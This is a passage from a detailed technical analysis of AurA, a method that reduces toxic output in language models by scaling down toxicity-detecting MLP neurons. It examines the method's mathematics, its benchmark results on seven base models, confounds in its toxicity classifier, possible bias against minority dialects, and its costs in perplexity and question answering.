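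The order of the seven values hasn't changed, so the neuron's AUROC is still 0.83. It detects toxic text as well as before but has less influence on the layers after it, whose weights were trained for the larger signal. A second run of AurA on the dampened model would dampen the neuron again. In the expanding layer of the first block, where no earlier dampening has changed the input, every neuron would get the same score as the first time. Its total factor would then be the square of the original, so a factor of 0.33 would become 0.11. Running AurA only once is therefore a convention, because the formula doesn't determine when the model has been dampened enough.

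### Folding the factors into the weights

AurA needs no extra computation during generation, because a linear layer can absorb the factors. Neuron $m$ in the expanding layer computes $z_m = w_m \cdot x + b_m$, where $w_m$ is the $m$-th row of $W_1$. Multiplying the result by $\alpha_m$ is the same as multiplying the row and the bias:

$$\alpha_m (w_m \cdot x + b_m) = (\alpha_m w_m)\cdot x + \alpha_m b_m$$

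Dampening one such neuron in GPT-2 XL means changing 1,600 weights and one bias once, before anyone uses the model. The edited model file is the same size and runs at the same speed on the same software. For the contracting layer, the same procedure applies to the rows of $W_2$.

Det-zero and DAMP can also be folded into the weights. Det-zero replaces a whole row with zeros, so recovering the row requires a copy of the original model. Anyone who has kept AurA's factors can reverse it by dividing each row by its factor, which restores the weights apart from small rounding errors.

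Wang and colleagues instead multiply the activations during generation. This adds about 5% to the response time (2.44 seconds instead of 2.32 on one graphics processor) and uses no more memory, but it lets an operator switch the dampening off at any moment. In a demonstration, the model described a caged puppy with profanities, then in neutral words with the dampening on, and then with profanities again once the dampening was removed.

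### Scaling before the non-linear function

Because AurA scales the pre-activation, the neuron's output after the non-linear function doesn't shrink by exactly the same factor. GPT-2 uses a function called GELU, defined as

$$\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For large positive $z$ the function returns nearly $z$ itself, and for very negative $z$ it returns nearly 0. Take a pre-activation of 3 and a factor of 0.33. Without dampening, the output is GELU(3) ≈ 3.0. With it, the output is GELU(1) ≈ 0.84, which is 28% of the original. The missing five percentage points come from $\Phi$, which is almost 1 at 3 but only 0.84 at 1. For other positive pre-activations the same factor leaves between about 25% and 33%.

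When a neuron's pre-activation is negative, dampening can increase its output in magnitude. A pre-activation of −3 normally produces an output of −0.004, so the neuron is effectively off. Dampening moves the pre-activation to −1, where GELU returns −0.16, so a neuron that was silent on a harmless sentence now contributes a small signal. This change is much smaller than the 2.2 drop in the same neuron's output when it is active, but an expert may be silent on most ordinary text, so the small signal could occur far more often than the large reduction.

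The contracting layer has no non-linear function after it, and the same effect can be larger there. Multiplying a value by the dampening factor moves it towards zero, which lowers it only if it was positive. Suppose a coordinate is usually −0.5 on toxic text and −2 on other text, with some overlap, and an AUROC of 0.9. After dampening with a factor of 0.2, the usual values are −0.1 and −0.4. The coordinate is now usually higher on non-toxic text (−0.4) than it was on toxic text before dampening (−0.5). If high values there make later layers more likely to produce toxic text, AurA's change to that coordinate pushes the model towards toxicity. AurA has no constant term to correct for this, whereas the method of Rodríguez and colleagues adds one, which brings the dampened values close to those that non-toxic text produces.

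The two kinds of neuron also differ in how much a single factor touches. Scaling a neuron in GPT-2 XL's expanding layer weakens what one detector contributes to all 1,600 outputs of the block. Scaling an output coordinate weakens what all 6,400 detectors contribute to that one coordinate, including those that have nothing to do with toxicity. The factors also combine. With $a_i$ as the factor of expanding neuron $i$ and $c_j$ as that of output coordinate $j$, the block computes

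$$y_j = c_j\Big(\sum_i W_{2,ji}\,\sigma(a_i z_i) + b_{2,j}\Big)$$

If $a_i$ = 0.33 and $z_i$ = 3, the neuron's output after GELU is 28% of its original value. If $c_j$ is also 0.8, 22% of the neuron's original contribution reaches coordinate $j$.

### Compounding in a gated MLP

Llama 2 and Mistral-7B have three linear layers in each MLP, so up to three factors can act on the same signal. Write $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the pre-activation of the gate and the value it multiplies, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ for their factors. The dampened block computes

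$$y_j = c_j \sum_i W_{\text{down},ji}\;\sigma(a_i g_i)\; b_i u_i$$

The non-linear function in these models is SiLU, which is $z$ divided by $1 + e^{-z}$ and has a shape similar to GELU. If the gate value $g_i$ is 3 and $u_i$ is 2, the undampened product is SiLU(3) × 2 ≈ 2.86 × 2 ≈ 5.7. Scaling $g_i$ by 0.33 and $u_i$ by 0.5 changes it to SiLU(1) × 1 ≈ 0.73, or 13% of the original. An output factor of 0.8 reduces this to 10%, although none of the three factors is below 0.33.

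The compounding varies widely across coordinates because AurA scores the gate and the value it multiplies separately. If $u_i$ is usually strongly negative on toxic text, its AUROC will be below 0.5 and AurA won't scale it down, even when its gate detects toxicity very well and the product of the two is large. So two coordinates that matter equally for toxic output can lose very different shares of their signal, depending only on the sign of one projection.

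Compounding doesn't matter for Det-zero, because SiLU(0) is 0 and setting either the gate or the other value to zero makes the whole product zero. A well-chosen Det-zero lowered toxicity more than AurA did on both gated models. The algebra doesn't explain why these models tolerate complete silencing so much better than MPT-7B does, and Suau and colleagues leave that question for future work.

Dampening also accumulates from block to block. If an early layer passes on a weaker signal of an insult, the detectors in later layers respond less to it, and AurA then scales down that weaker response as well. Wang and colleagues averaged the activations of sampled experts in one of the three kinds of layer, before and after dampening, and found the largest drop in layers 10 to 25 of 32. This is consistent with accumulation, but the experts in the earliest layers had low activations before dampening,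 so those activations could not fall as far.

### The ablation on MPT-7B

AurA differs from the simpler methods in which neurons it acts on and how strongly it scales each one. Suau and colleagues separated the effects of these two choices on MPT-7B, which has an RTP score of 0.333 and a perplexity of 5.98 before any intervention.

| Method | Neurons | Fall in RTP score | Rise in perplexity | Settings to tune |
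|---|---|---|---|---|
| Det-zero | best $k$ | 1.1 times | 0.06 | $k$ |
| Det-zero | all with AUROC above 0.5 | not reported | to over 1,000 | none |
| DAMP | best $k$ | 2.3 times | 0.92 | $k$ and $\alpha$ |
| DAMP | all with AUROC above 0.5 | not reported | to over 1,000 | $\alpha$ |
| AurA | all with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8 times | 0.34 | none |

The comparison makes a good case for graded factors when acting on every neuron above chance, because Det-zero and DAMP both wreck the model on that set and AurA does not. DAMP's perplexity of over 1,000 can't hold for every constant, since constants near 1 barely change the model. It presumably comes from $\alpha$ = 0.5, which was the best constant for a much smaller set of neurons. A milder constant, such as 0.95, might have worked better on the full set.

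It is less clear whether to act on every neuron above chance. DAMP reduced toxicity more with far fewer neurons. Suau and colleagues write that AurA can reduce toxicity further because it can act on more neurons, but the ablation can't confirm this because it doesn't include AurA's factors applied to only the top few thousand neurons. If that version worked as well, there would be no benefit to changing the other 166,000 or so. Randomly shuffling AurA's factors among the neurons would also be a useful test, since the existing random control applies DAMP to thousands of neurons and provides little evidence about mild changes to a quarter of the network.

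Tuned DAMP removes more toxicity than AurA but raises perplexity by 15%, compared with 6% for AurA, so neither is clearly better. Suau and colleagues describe the two as giving similar results on MPT-7B and on other models, and the Pareto curves support this. DAMP's result may slightly overstate how well it works, since the researchers seem to have picked $k$ and $\alpha$ using the same toxicity scores that they report. AurA's practical advantage is that it gets close to tuned DAMP in one attempt.

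### How far is AurA free of hyperparameters?

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone has to choose before running a method. Suau and colleagues call AurA "hyperparameter-free", though their abstract makthe narrower claim that it has no "model-dependent" hyperparameters. The narrower claim holds up well, since they used the same formula and the same source of comments on models from 1.5 to 40 billion parameters, without adjusting anything for a particular model. But several choices that apply to every model remain, and some have large effects.

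The choice of sentences probably matters most. Wang and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. They compared factors computed from text alone with factors computed from their own pairs of images and text. With either set, the model gave harmful responses to 6% of 313 test examples. But with the text-only factors, 161 of the 313 responses were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with only 3 for the other set. The formula was the same both times, so the data alone decided whether the model went on giving full answers. (The two datasets differ in more than the presence of images, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible.)

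A cut-off of 0.5 suits AurA's formula because the factor is already 1 at that point, so neurons just above and just below it get almost the same treatment. A cut-off of 0.6 would create a jump, with a neuron at 0.59 left alone and a neuron at 0.61 reduced to 78%. A cut-off below 0.5 would be worse, because the formula would amplify some neurons. For example, a neuron with an AUROC of 0.4 would get a factor of 1.2. The cut-off in Wang and colleagues' method is adjustable, but they kept it at 0.5 for their main experiments after finding that lower values could raise the rate of harmful responses.

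Another choice is how to combine a neuron's activations across tokens. In AurA, this affects both the ranking of the neurons and how strongly each one is dampened, because both depend on the neuron's AUROC. The choice of layers also matters, and Rodríguez and colleagues had to find the best type by testing. In two newer models, Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3 (8B), AurA worked best on the MLP layers, so the original choice seems sound.

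The factor could also follow a curve instead of a straight line as AUROC rises. For example, 1 minus the squared Gini coefficient would still be 1 at chance and 0 for a perfect detector. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.7 would then keep 84% of its pre-activation instead of 60%, and one at 0.9 would keep 36% instead of 20%. This would concentrate the intervention on the strongest experts. The ablation compares the straight line with constant factors but not with other curves.

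What users may miss most is a way to adjust the strength. Rodríguez and colleagues criticise AurA's conditioning as "fixed, uncontrollable". Their own method has a setting $\lambda$ that moves each activation part of the way from its original value to its new one. The same idea would give AurA the factor

$$\alpha_m(\lambda) = 1 - \lambda\,(1 - \alpha_m)$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.5, a factor of 0.33 becomes 0.67. With $\lambda$ = 1 the result is ordinary AurA, and with $\lambda$ = 0 it is the original model. Rodríguez and colleagues ran AurA without this setting in their comparisons. It would be easy to add and to fold into the weights, and it would help an operator who finds that AurA damages a particular model too much. However, $\lambda$ would be a hyperparameter that needs testing, which AurA was meant to avoid, though searching over one number takes much less computation than searching over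 $k$ and $\alpha$ together.

### The same dampening for every text

Once the factors are in the weights, they apply to everything the model reads and writes, toxic or not. Suau and colleagues call this a static intervention. They speculate that a dynamic one, which acts only when the model detects a particular behaviour or concept, would preserve more of the model's abilities, but they did not try it.

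Two of them later helped test this idea on other methods. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) add a small classifier to each layer where they intervene. The classifier uses the model's internal representation of a token to estimate how much the token resembles toxic text, as a number $h$ between 0 and 1, and the intervention takes effect in proportion to $h$. They trained these classifiers on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences and combined them with three methods that mostly shift activations instead of dampening them. With each method, all three models tested produced less toxic text with the classifiers than without them, under the same limits on how much perplexity could rise and test accuracy could fall.

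They did not include AurA, but the formula carries over directly. A neuron's factor at a given token would be

$$\alpha_m(h) = 1 - h\,(1 - \alpha_m)$$

A factor of 0.33 would become 0.97 on a harmless token with $h$ = 0.05 and 0.40 on a clearly toxic one with $h$ = 0.9. Since $h$ never exceeds 1, the dampening could never be stronger than in ordinary AurA. This would probably damage ordinary text less but allow slightly more toxicity. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues saw this pattern when they added the classifiers without increasing the strength. Their largest gains came when they used the protection on harmless text to intervene more strongly elsewhere. AurA would need a strength setting to benefit in the same way.

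A dynamic version also couldn't be folded into the weights, because a fixed weight can't depend on the token. The extra computation would be small, at about two operations per dimension for each classifier and token, plus the scaling itself. Timing may be the harder problem, because many toxic continuations in RealToxicityPrompts follow harmless prompts. A classifier that responds only once the text looks toxic would leave the neurons at nearly full strength while the model generates the first toxic words.

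## How much less toxic does the generated text become?

In the main experiment by Suau and colleagues, AurA lowered the RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) score of all seven base models, by factors ranging from 1.3 on GPT-2 XL to 2.2 on Mistral-7B. The results date from 2024. OpenAI released GPT-2 XL in 2019, and the other six models came out in 2023. None of the seven had gone through the instruction training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

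### Scores on seven models

The researchers sampled 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens from each model for each of 5,000 prompts, then used the RoBERTa classifier to label every continuation. In the table, each arrow points from the unmodified model's number to the number for the same model with AurA.

| Model | RTP, all prompts | Fall | RTP, toxic prompts | RTP, non-toxic prompts | HONEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
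| Mistral-7B | 0.380 → 0.173 | 2.2 times | 0.738 → 0.486 | 0.283 → 0.088 | 0.196 → 0.166 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 → 0.180 | 2.1 times | 0.737 → 0.522 | 0.286 → 0.087 | 0.246 → 0.153 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 → 0.187 | 1.8 times | 0.698 → 0.528 | 0.233 → 0.094 | 0.226 → 0.169 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.379 → 0.218 | 1.7 times | 0.746 → 0.572 | 0.280 → 0.122 | 0.221 → 0.172 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 → 0.243 | 1.6 times | 0.746 → 0.621 | 0.299 → 0.140 | 0.231 → 0.176 |
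| MPT-30B | 0.392 → 0.240 | 1.6 times | 0.751 → 0.615 | 0.294 → 0.138 | 0.194 → 0.148 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 → 0.289 | 1.3 times | 0.751 → 0.679 | 0.282 → 0.183 | 0.228 → 0.184 |

These drops are too large to be due to chance. With 5,000 prompts, a score near 0.38 has a standard error of about 0.007, and even GPT-2 XL improved by 0.093.

The share of toxic continuations fell by a larger factor than the RTP score did. If all prompts were alike, Mistral-7B's scores would mean that the share fell from 1.9% to 0.76%, a factor of 2.5. For GPT-2 XL, the same conversion gives a factor of 1.4.

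AurA helped more on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones. On Mistral-7B, the score fell by a factor of 3.2 on non-toxic prompts and 1.5 on toxic prompts. Part of that gap arises because the score flattens at high rates, but the rates per continuation still fell by factors of 3.6 and 2.0. This may be because a toxic prompt puts abuse into the context, and AurA doesn't change the attention layers that carry it forward to later tokens. Toxic prompts make up about 21% of the sample, but they accounted for about 41% of the prompts that led Mistral-7B to a toxic continuation before AurA and about 60% afterwards.

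Suau and colleagues conclude that AurA works at every scale they tested. It did lower toxicity in the largest models, but in both families with two sizes, the larger model improved less. AurA also disturbed the larger models less. It raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 0.24 in Falcon-40B and by 0.52 in Falcon-7B, so it may be a milder intervention at the larger size. The weak result on GPT-2 XL is easier to explain. Its best neurons detect toxicity less well than the best neurons of any other model in the study, so the formula dampens them least.

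The improvements are smaller on HONEST, the benchmark that looks for hurtful words from a lexicon. They range from a factor of 1.2 to 1.6, and Mistral-7B, which improved most on RTP, improved least on HONEST. The two benchmarks differ in both their prompts and their way of judging, so we can't tell from the scores which difference explains the smaller gains. Suau and colleagues find the larger gains on RTP encouraging because its prompts are harder than HONEST's simple template sentences. Alternatively, the RTP classifier may be particularly sensitive to the kind of text that AurA suppresses.

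### The two models on which Det-zero does better

Det-zero lowered the RTP score by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.1 on five of the seven models. But it beat AurA on every toxicity measure on Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, the two models with gated MLPs.

| Model | Method | RTP, all prompts | RTP, toxic prompts | RTP, non-toxic prompts | HONEST | Rise in Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | AurA | 0.173 | 0.486 | 0.088 | 0.166 | 0.72 |
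| Mistral-7B | Det-zero | 0.103 | 0.341 | 0.040 | 0.143 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | AurA | 0.218 | 0.572 | 0.122 | 0.172 | 1.98 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Det-zero | 0.131 | 0.466 | 0.043 | 0.158 | 1.94 |

The comparison favours Det-zero in one respect. AurA had a single attempt at each model, whereas the researchers tried many values of $k$ for Det-zero and reported the one with the lowest toxicity, provided that it raised perplexity by less than 2 points. That limit is generous for Llama 2, whose perplexity was only 5.98 to begin with, and the chosen $k$ uses nearly all of it. But the search can't account for the exception. MPT-7B started from the same perplexity of 5.98 and had the same limit, and no value of $k$ lowered its toxicity by more than a factor of 1.1. On Mistral-7B, Det-zero even did less damage to perplexity than AurA did. (On Llama 2, its cost shows up in question answering instead.)

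Suau and colleagues again give the gated MLP as a possible explanation, and they suggest that searching more widely for experts might make the method less sensitive to a model's architecture. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither has been tested. The evidence about the gate comes from only two models, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, which also share other features, such as a simpler way of normalising activations than the other five models use. The cleanest test would be to train two small models that differ only in the gate and apply Det-zero to both. Zeroing experts in only one of Mistral-7B's three kinds of MLP layer at a time would take less compute and would at least show where the benefit comes from.

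The exception matters more now than in 2024 because gated MLPs have become common. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 both have them. For someone with a gated model and enough compute to search for $k$, these results are a reason to try Det-zero before settling on AurA.

### How probable toxic text becomes

RTP measures what a model writes, while perplexity on toxic comments measures how little probability the model gives to abuse that people have already written. Suau and colleagues computed this perplexity on six categories of Jigsaw comments: toxic, severely toxic, identity hate, threats, insults and obscenity. Across models and categories, AurA raised it by a median of 193 points, while perplexity on Wikipedia text changed by between −1 and +2.

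Those raw numbers exaggerate the contrast, because toxic comments start from a much higher perplexity. Ratios are fairer. On Mistral-7B, perplexity on toxic comments rose from 167.6 to 299.1, a factor of 1.78, and on Wikipedia text it rose from 6.24 to 6.96, a factor of 1.115. Each factor is also the amount by which the probability of a typical token fell. Over a text of 20 tokens these small falls multiply:

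$$1.78^{20} \approx 100{,}000 \qquad\qquad 1.115^{20} \approx 9$$

A toxic comment of that length became about 100,000 times less probable, while a Wikipedia passage became about 9 times less probable. AurA is selective, even though it applies the same dampening factors to every text.

AurA multiplies perplexity on the general toxic category by 1.3 to 2.0 for six of the models. For Llama 2 it multiplies it by 68, from 56.7 to more than 3,800, yet Llama 2's RTP score fell by less than Mistral-7B's. The probability a model assigns to other people's toxic comments is therefore a poor guide to how often it will write its own. A model can assign a tiny probability to a long, unusual comment and still write a short insult when the prompt leads up to one. Even before AurA, Llama 2's perplexity on severely toxic comments was unusually low, at 22 compared with 124 to 220 for the other models. It could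 be that its training data contained these comments, which have been public for years, and that AurA disrupted its memory of them, but this is speculation.

The experiment also lacks a control. Toxic comments differ from Wikipedia articles in more than toxicity: they are also more informal, address somebody directly and contain more misspellings. If AurA made all informal writing less probable, perplexity would rise on toxic comments and stay almost flat on Wikipedia, as it did. Measuring perplexity on the non-toxic comments in the same Jigsaw dataset would distinguish this from an effect specific to toxicity, but Suau and colleagues don't report it for any of the models.

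### A shared source for the neurons and the classifier

All the RTP scores depend on the RoBERTa classifier, which replaced Perspective. Its kappa of 0.66 with Perspective and the share of texts that each flagged imply that the two agreed on about 83% of the texts. Perspective alone flagged about 16%, and the RoBERTa classifier alone flagged about 1%. The RoBERTa classifier therefore probably misses most of the kinds of toxic text that Perspective misses.

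Suau and colleagues write that they checked the candidate classifiers' training data to make sure that none of it overlapped with the data used to find the experts. This is hard to accept, because their own table lists the 2018 Jigsaw set, the source of the 2,500 comments, as part of the chosen classifier's training data. The classifier's model card, s-nlp's *Toxicity Classification Model*, confirms that the training data combine the English parts of the Jigsaw sets from 2018, 2019 and 2020, around 2 million examples in total. The classifier's AUROC of 0.98, which Suau and colleagues cite as a sign of its quality, also comes from the test set of the first Jigsaw competition. There might still be no overlap between individual comments, if the 2,500 came from a part of the data that was not used to train the classifier. But the AurA paper gives no evidence for this, and separate comments would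 still share Jigsaw's labelling conventions.

Suau and colleagues also wanted to avoid an overlap because they were comparing AurA with DExperts, which steers a model with two smaller models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. Those two models were trained on Jigsaw data, and the researchers worried that Perspective, which Jigsaw built, would favour them. The replacement for Perspective has the same problem. This may not bias the comparison between AurA and DExperts, since both use Jigsaw's labels, but it could put methods that use no Jigsaw data at a disadvantage.

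Using the same labels to choose neurons and to train the toxicity classifier can inflate the result. Suppose Jigsaw's annotators labelled nearly every comment containing a swear word as toxic, even the friendly ones. Neurons that respond to swearing would then get a high AUROC, AurA would dampen them, and the model would generate fewer swear words. A classifier trained on the same labels would show a large fall in toxicity, even if the model still generated insults in clean language. That result would be correct under the annotators' use of the term but would overstate the fall in toxicity as most people understand it.

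Jigsaw's labels do seem to have this weakness. *Bye Bye Perspective API*, co-written by Pieter Delobelle, one of AurA's two lead authors, discusses Detoxify, an open classifier trained on the same three competitions. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". The labels also fit Jigsaw's published definition only loosely, because it requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while annotators were told that either property was enough.

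Choosing a classifier from outside the Jigsaw family would not have been easy. Suau and colleagues tried six others, and none agreed with Perspective at a kappa above 0.47. The share of the same texts that they flagged as toxic ranged from 6% to 88%. Some of them detect hate speech, which is a narrower category than toxicity, so they weren't all measuring the same thing. Still, a method's apparent success could depend heavily on the choice of classifier. Scoring AurA's continuations with two or three of these classifiers would have shown how much its results depend on that choice.

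Two checks in the AurA paper depend less on Jigsaw's labels. HONEST uses a word list, and in a small human evaluation, annotators picked AurA's text as the less toxic one more often than the original. Both show an improvement, as the RTP scores do, so the classifier alone is unlikely to explain it. Because the classifier is open, anyone can also download the same version and recompute the scores after Jigsaw closes Perspective, which it is doing without offering users direct migration support.

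The division into toxic and non-toxic prompts is older than this classifier, since it relies on Perspective's 2020 scores. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites a later rescoring of RTP in which around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. By Perspective's later standard, roughly half of the "toxic" prompts in AurA's results would not be toxic. The newer labels wouldn't change the overall scores, but they might change the difference between AurA's effects on toxic and non-toxic prompts.

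### False alarms and hidden abuse

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) found early evidence that classifiers become less reliable as models improve. They made a model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic by filtering its training data, filtering its output, steering its internal state with PPLM, and combining these methods. They then had people rate the continuations. On average, the ratings improved along with the scores from the Perspective classifier, so the scores were still useful for comparing methods. But after the strongest interventions, raters judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the texts that Perspective flagged from the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

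The benchmark's short continuations also caused errors. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens can be too few to judge, and that cutting a text off mid-word can leave a fragment that looks like an obscenity, such as "ass" from "assistant". Agreement between Perspective and the raters tended to improve with longer texts.

False alarms matter more after an intervention than before it, because there is less real toxicity left to outweigh them. If a classifier wrongly flagged just 0.3% of harmless continuations, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still get a score of

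$$1 - 0.997^{25} \approx 0.07$$

With AurA, Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B score about 0.09 on non-toxic prompts, so false alarms could make up much of the remaining measured toxicity. The RoBERTa classifier's error rate on such text is unknown. Its model card, by s-nlp, reports an F1-score of 0.76 on Jigsaw's test comments. If the classifier misses about as many toxic comments as it flags by mistake, about a quarter of its flags are wrong on that test set.

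The classifier's false alarms could distort AurA's results in either direction. If they occur at the same rate with and without AurA, they make AurA look weaker than it is. On non-toxic prompts, Mistral-7B's estimated rate of toxic continuations falls from 1.32% to 0.37%, a factor of 3.6. If 0.2 percentage points of each figure were false alarms, the real factor would be nearly 7. But if AurA also makes the model less likely to use harmless words that set off the classifier, part of the measured drop is a drop in false alarms, and AurA looks better than it is.

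Classifiers also miss abuse, especially when it is polite. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including Perspective, with more than five million queries. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. All five missed too much implicit hate, which avoids slurs and sometimes doesn't name its target. One example in the paper is the claim that a person's worth correlates with the melanin in their skin. All five also too often flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate speech.

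AurA could miss implicit abuse in the same way, since it finds its neurons using the kind of labels these classifiers were trained on. Suau and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having relevant examples in the dataset. If few of the 500 toxic comments are politely hateful, neurons that respond to such comments won't rank highly, and the RoBERTa classifier probably won't detect polite hatred in the model's output.

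A recent test of DExperts shows how hard this is to measure. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) applied it to the smallest GPT-2 and scored one continuation per prompt with Perspective. Perspective rated 100% of the continuations safe on prompts from RTP and 98.5% on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written implicit hate speech. They conclude that DExperts is weaker against implicit hate. That may well be true, but Perspective misses implicit hate, so 98.5% is probably too high and the test can't show how large the weakness is. AurA's main experiment included no prompts of this kind.

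### Text by and about minorities

A model can also get a better toxicity score by avoiding writing about certain people. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, used the kind of control that AurA's perplexity test lacks. They applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium and measured perplexity on toxic tweets and on harmless tweets that were in mainstream "white-aligned" English, were in African-American English, or mentioned minorities. Perplexity rose on the toxic tweets, as intended. With PPLM, however, it also rose by a factor of 2.1 on the harmless mainstream tweets and 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities.

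Stronger detoxification widened the disparity between African-American English and mainstream English. Without GeDi, a method that uses a smaller model to adjust a model's predictions, perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on mainstream English. At GeDi's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers who read the continuations found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African-American English.

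Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments, which again came from Jigsaw. Annotators who don't know African-American English may mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse is aimed at minorities, so the word "Muslim" appears more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. Any method that learns from such labels can pick up these associations. Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern after filtering their model's training data with Perspective. Before the filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well. Afterwards, it predicted both less well, especially those about women. Its predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in mainstream English.

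AurA could acquire the same bias through its ranking. If the toxic comments mention gay people more often than the non-toxic ones do, a neuron that responds to the word "gay" will score above 0.5, and AurA will dampen it on every text, including friendly ones. The effect may be mild, since AurA scales weak detectors down only slightly. But the RTP score would not reveal the bias, and might even improve because of it. If the classifier sometimes flags harmless mentions of gay people, a model that mentions them less will get a better score.

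Suau and colleagues measured perplexity only on Wikipedia and on toxic comments, so the size of this effect in AurA is unknown. Repeating Xu and colleagues' test on AurA would help, but perplexity alone could fail to reveal the problem, as Welbl and colleagues show with a filter that discards unwanted texts after the model has written them. If at least 1% of texts pass the filter, it adds no more than $-\ln(0.01)/100 \approx 0.046$ to the loss per token on a text of 100 tokens, which raises perplexity by at most about 5%, even if the filter is biased against every text about women. A more direct check would be to count how often a model mentions each group with and without AurA, using the continuations researchers already generate for RTP.

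## What does dampening cost in fluency, coherence and knowledge?

Perplexity on Wikipedia is the main evidence that AurA leaves a model's other abilities intact. By this measure, Suau and colleagues found at most modest damage in six of their seven base models. Their other tests were less favourable. Falcon-7B lost two fifths of its score on a trivia test. Human readers rated AurA's text less coherent than the original model's more than twice as often as they rated it more coherent.

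### Perplexity on Wikipedia

| Model | No intervention | With AurA | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 29.07 | 28.11 | −0.96 | −3% |
| Falcon-40B | 7.39 | 7.63 | +0.24 | +3% |
| MPT-30B | 5.72 | 5.98 | +0.26 | +5% |
| MPT-7B | 5.98 | 6.32 | +0.34 | +6% |
| Falcon-7B | 9.00 | 9.52 | +0.52 | +6% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.24 | 6.96 | +0.72 | +12% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 5.98 | 7.96 | +1.98 | +33% |

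The seven changes average +0.44. Suau and colleagues give the average as 0.59 in their text and 1.39 in a figure caption, but neither number matches their results for the individual models.

Llama 2's perplexity rose by 1.98 points, or 33%, which means that a typical Wikipedia token became a quarter less probable. The same rise would be only 7% for GPT-2 XL, so percentages are more informative here than points.

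Even a rise of a few percent in perplexity can be large compared with the differences between models. With AurA, MPT-30B has a perplexity of 5.98, the same as MPT-7B without it. Dampening therefore erases the larger model's advantage in perplexity, though the dampened MPT-30B still answers questions much better than MPT-7B. In the Falcon family, the larger model's perplexity rises by only about 15% of the gap between the two sizes.

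GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia improved, perhaps because AurA shifted probability from informal writing to formal prose like Wikipedia's. If so, Wikipedia is a lenient test, and perplexity might have risen more on forum posts or fiction.

Perplexity on a fixed text also doesn't measure how well a model continues after its own mistakes. Where the model would have written nonsense, the test continues from the real token. In actual generation, the nonsense would stay in the context and could lead to more of it.

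Because perplexity averages over all tokens, a small rise can also come from large drops in the probability of a few tokens. If one token in a hundred became 20 times less probable and the rest stayed the same, perplexity would rise by a factor of $20^{0.01} \approx 1.03$, about as much as it did in Falcon-40B. Names, dates and places make up a small share of most text, so a model could lose many facts with little effect on its perplexity.

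The perplexity of generated text can also be a poor measure of fluency. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had a large language model rate the fluency of text from 48 combinations of models and interventions, and used another model to compute the text's perplexity. The rank correlation between the two was 0. Some low-perplexity text was fluent, but some was repetitive and therefore easy to predict, such as a loop of "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". A simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Macocco and colleagues, who include three of AurA's authors, did not test AurA. These correlations also come from experiments that added a subject to the text instead of removing toxicity.

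Perplexity can also be noisy. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, dampening selected MLP neurons in Llama 3.2 (3B) raised perplexity from 12.99 to 21.87 on ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences with polite rewrites, and silencing them raised it from 12.96 to 135.37. But for a small Gemma model, perplexity before any intervention ranged from 12.51 to 22.04 between experiments on the same dataset. Noise of that size might explain the increase from dampening, but the increase from silencing is too large.

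### Question answering

Suau and colleagues tested the models zero-shot, meaning without worked examples, on five question-answering tasks. Four of the tasks are multiple choice. PIQA covers everyday physics, SIQA covers social situations, HellaSwag involves choosing how a described scene continues, and TruthfulQA covers questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. In TriviaQA, the model has to write the answer itself.

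| Model | Average of five tasks | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38.9 → 38.9 | 6.0 → 4.9 | 38.5 → 39.5 | 40.0 → 39.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 50.4 → 48.0 | 38.2 → 22.7 | 34.3 → 39.7 | 57.8 → 55.9 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 → 56.9 | 52.7 → 47.9 | 41.6 → 46.9 | 64.0 → 63.3 |
| MPT-7B | 47.9 → 46.6 | 27.5 → 18.1 | 33.4 → 38.2 | 57.2 → 55.9 |
| MPT-30B | 55.2 → 54.2 | 52.8 → 47.2 | 38.4 → 39.5 | 60.9 → 60.0 |
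| Mistral-7B | 57.3 → 57.2 | 59.3 → 56.7 | 42.6 → 45.1 | 61.2 → 60.7 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52.9 → 53.1 | 49.0 → 46.4 | 39.0 → 41.0 | 57.1 → 56.7 |

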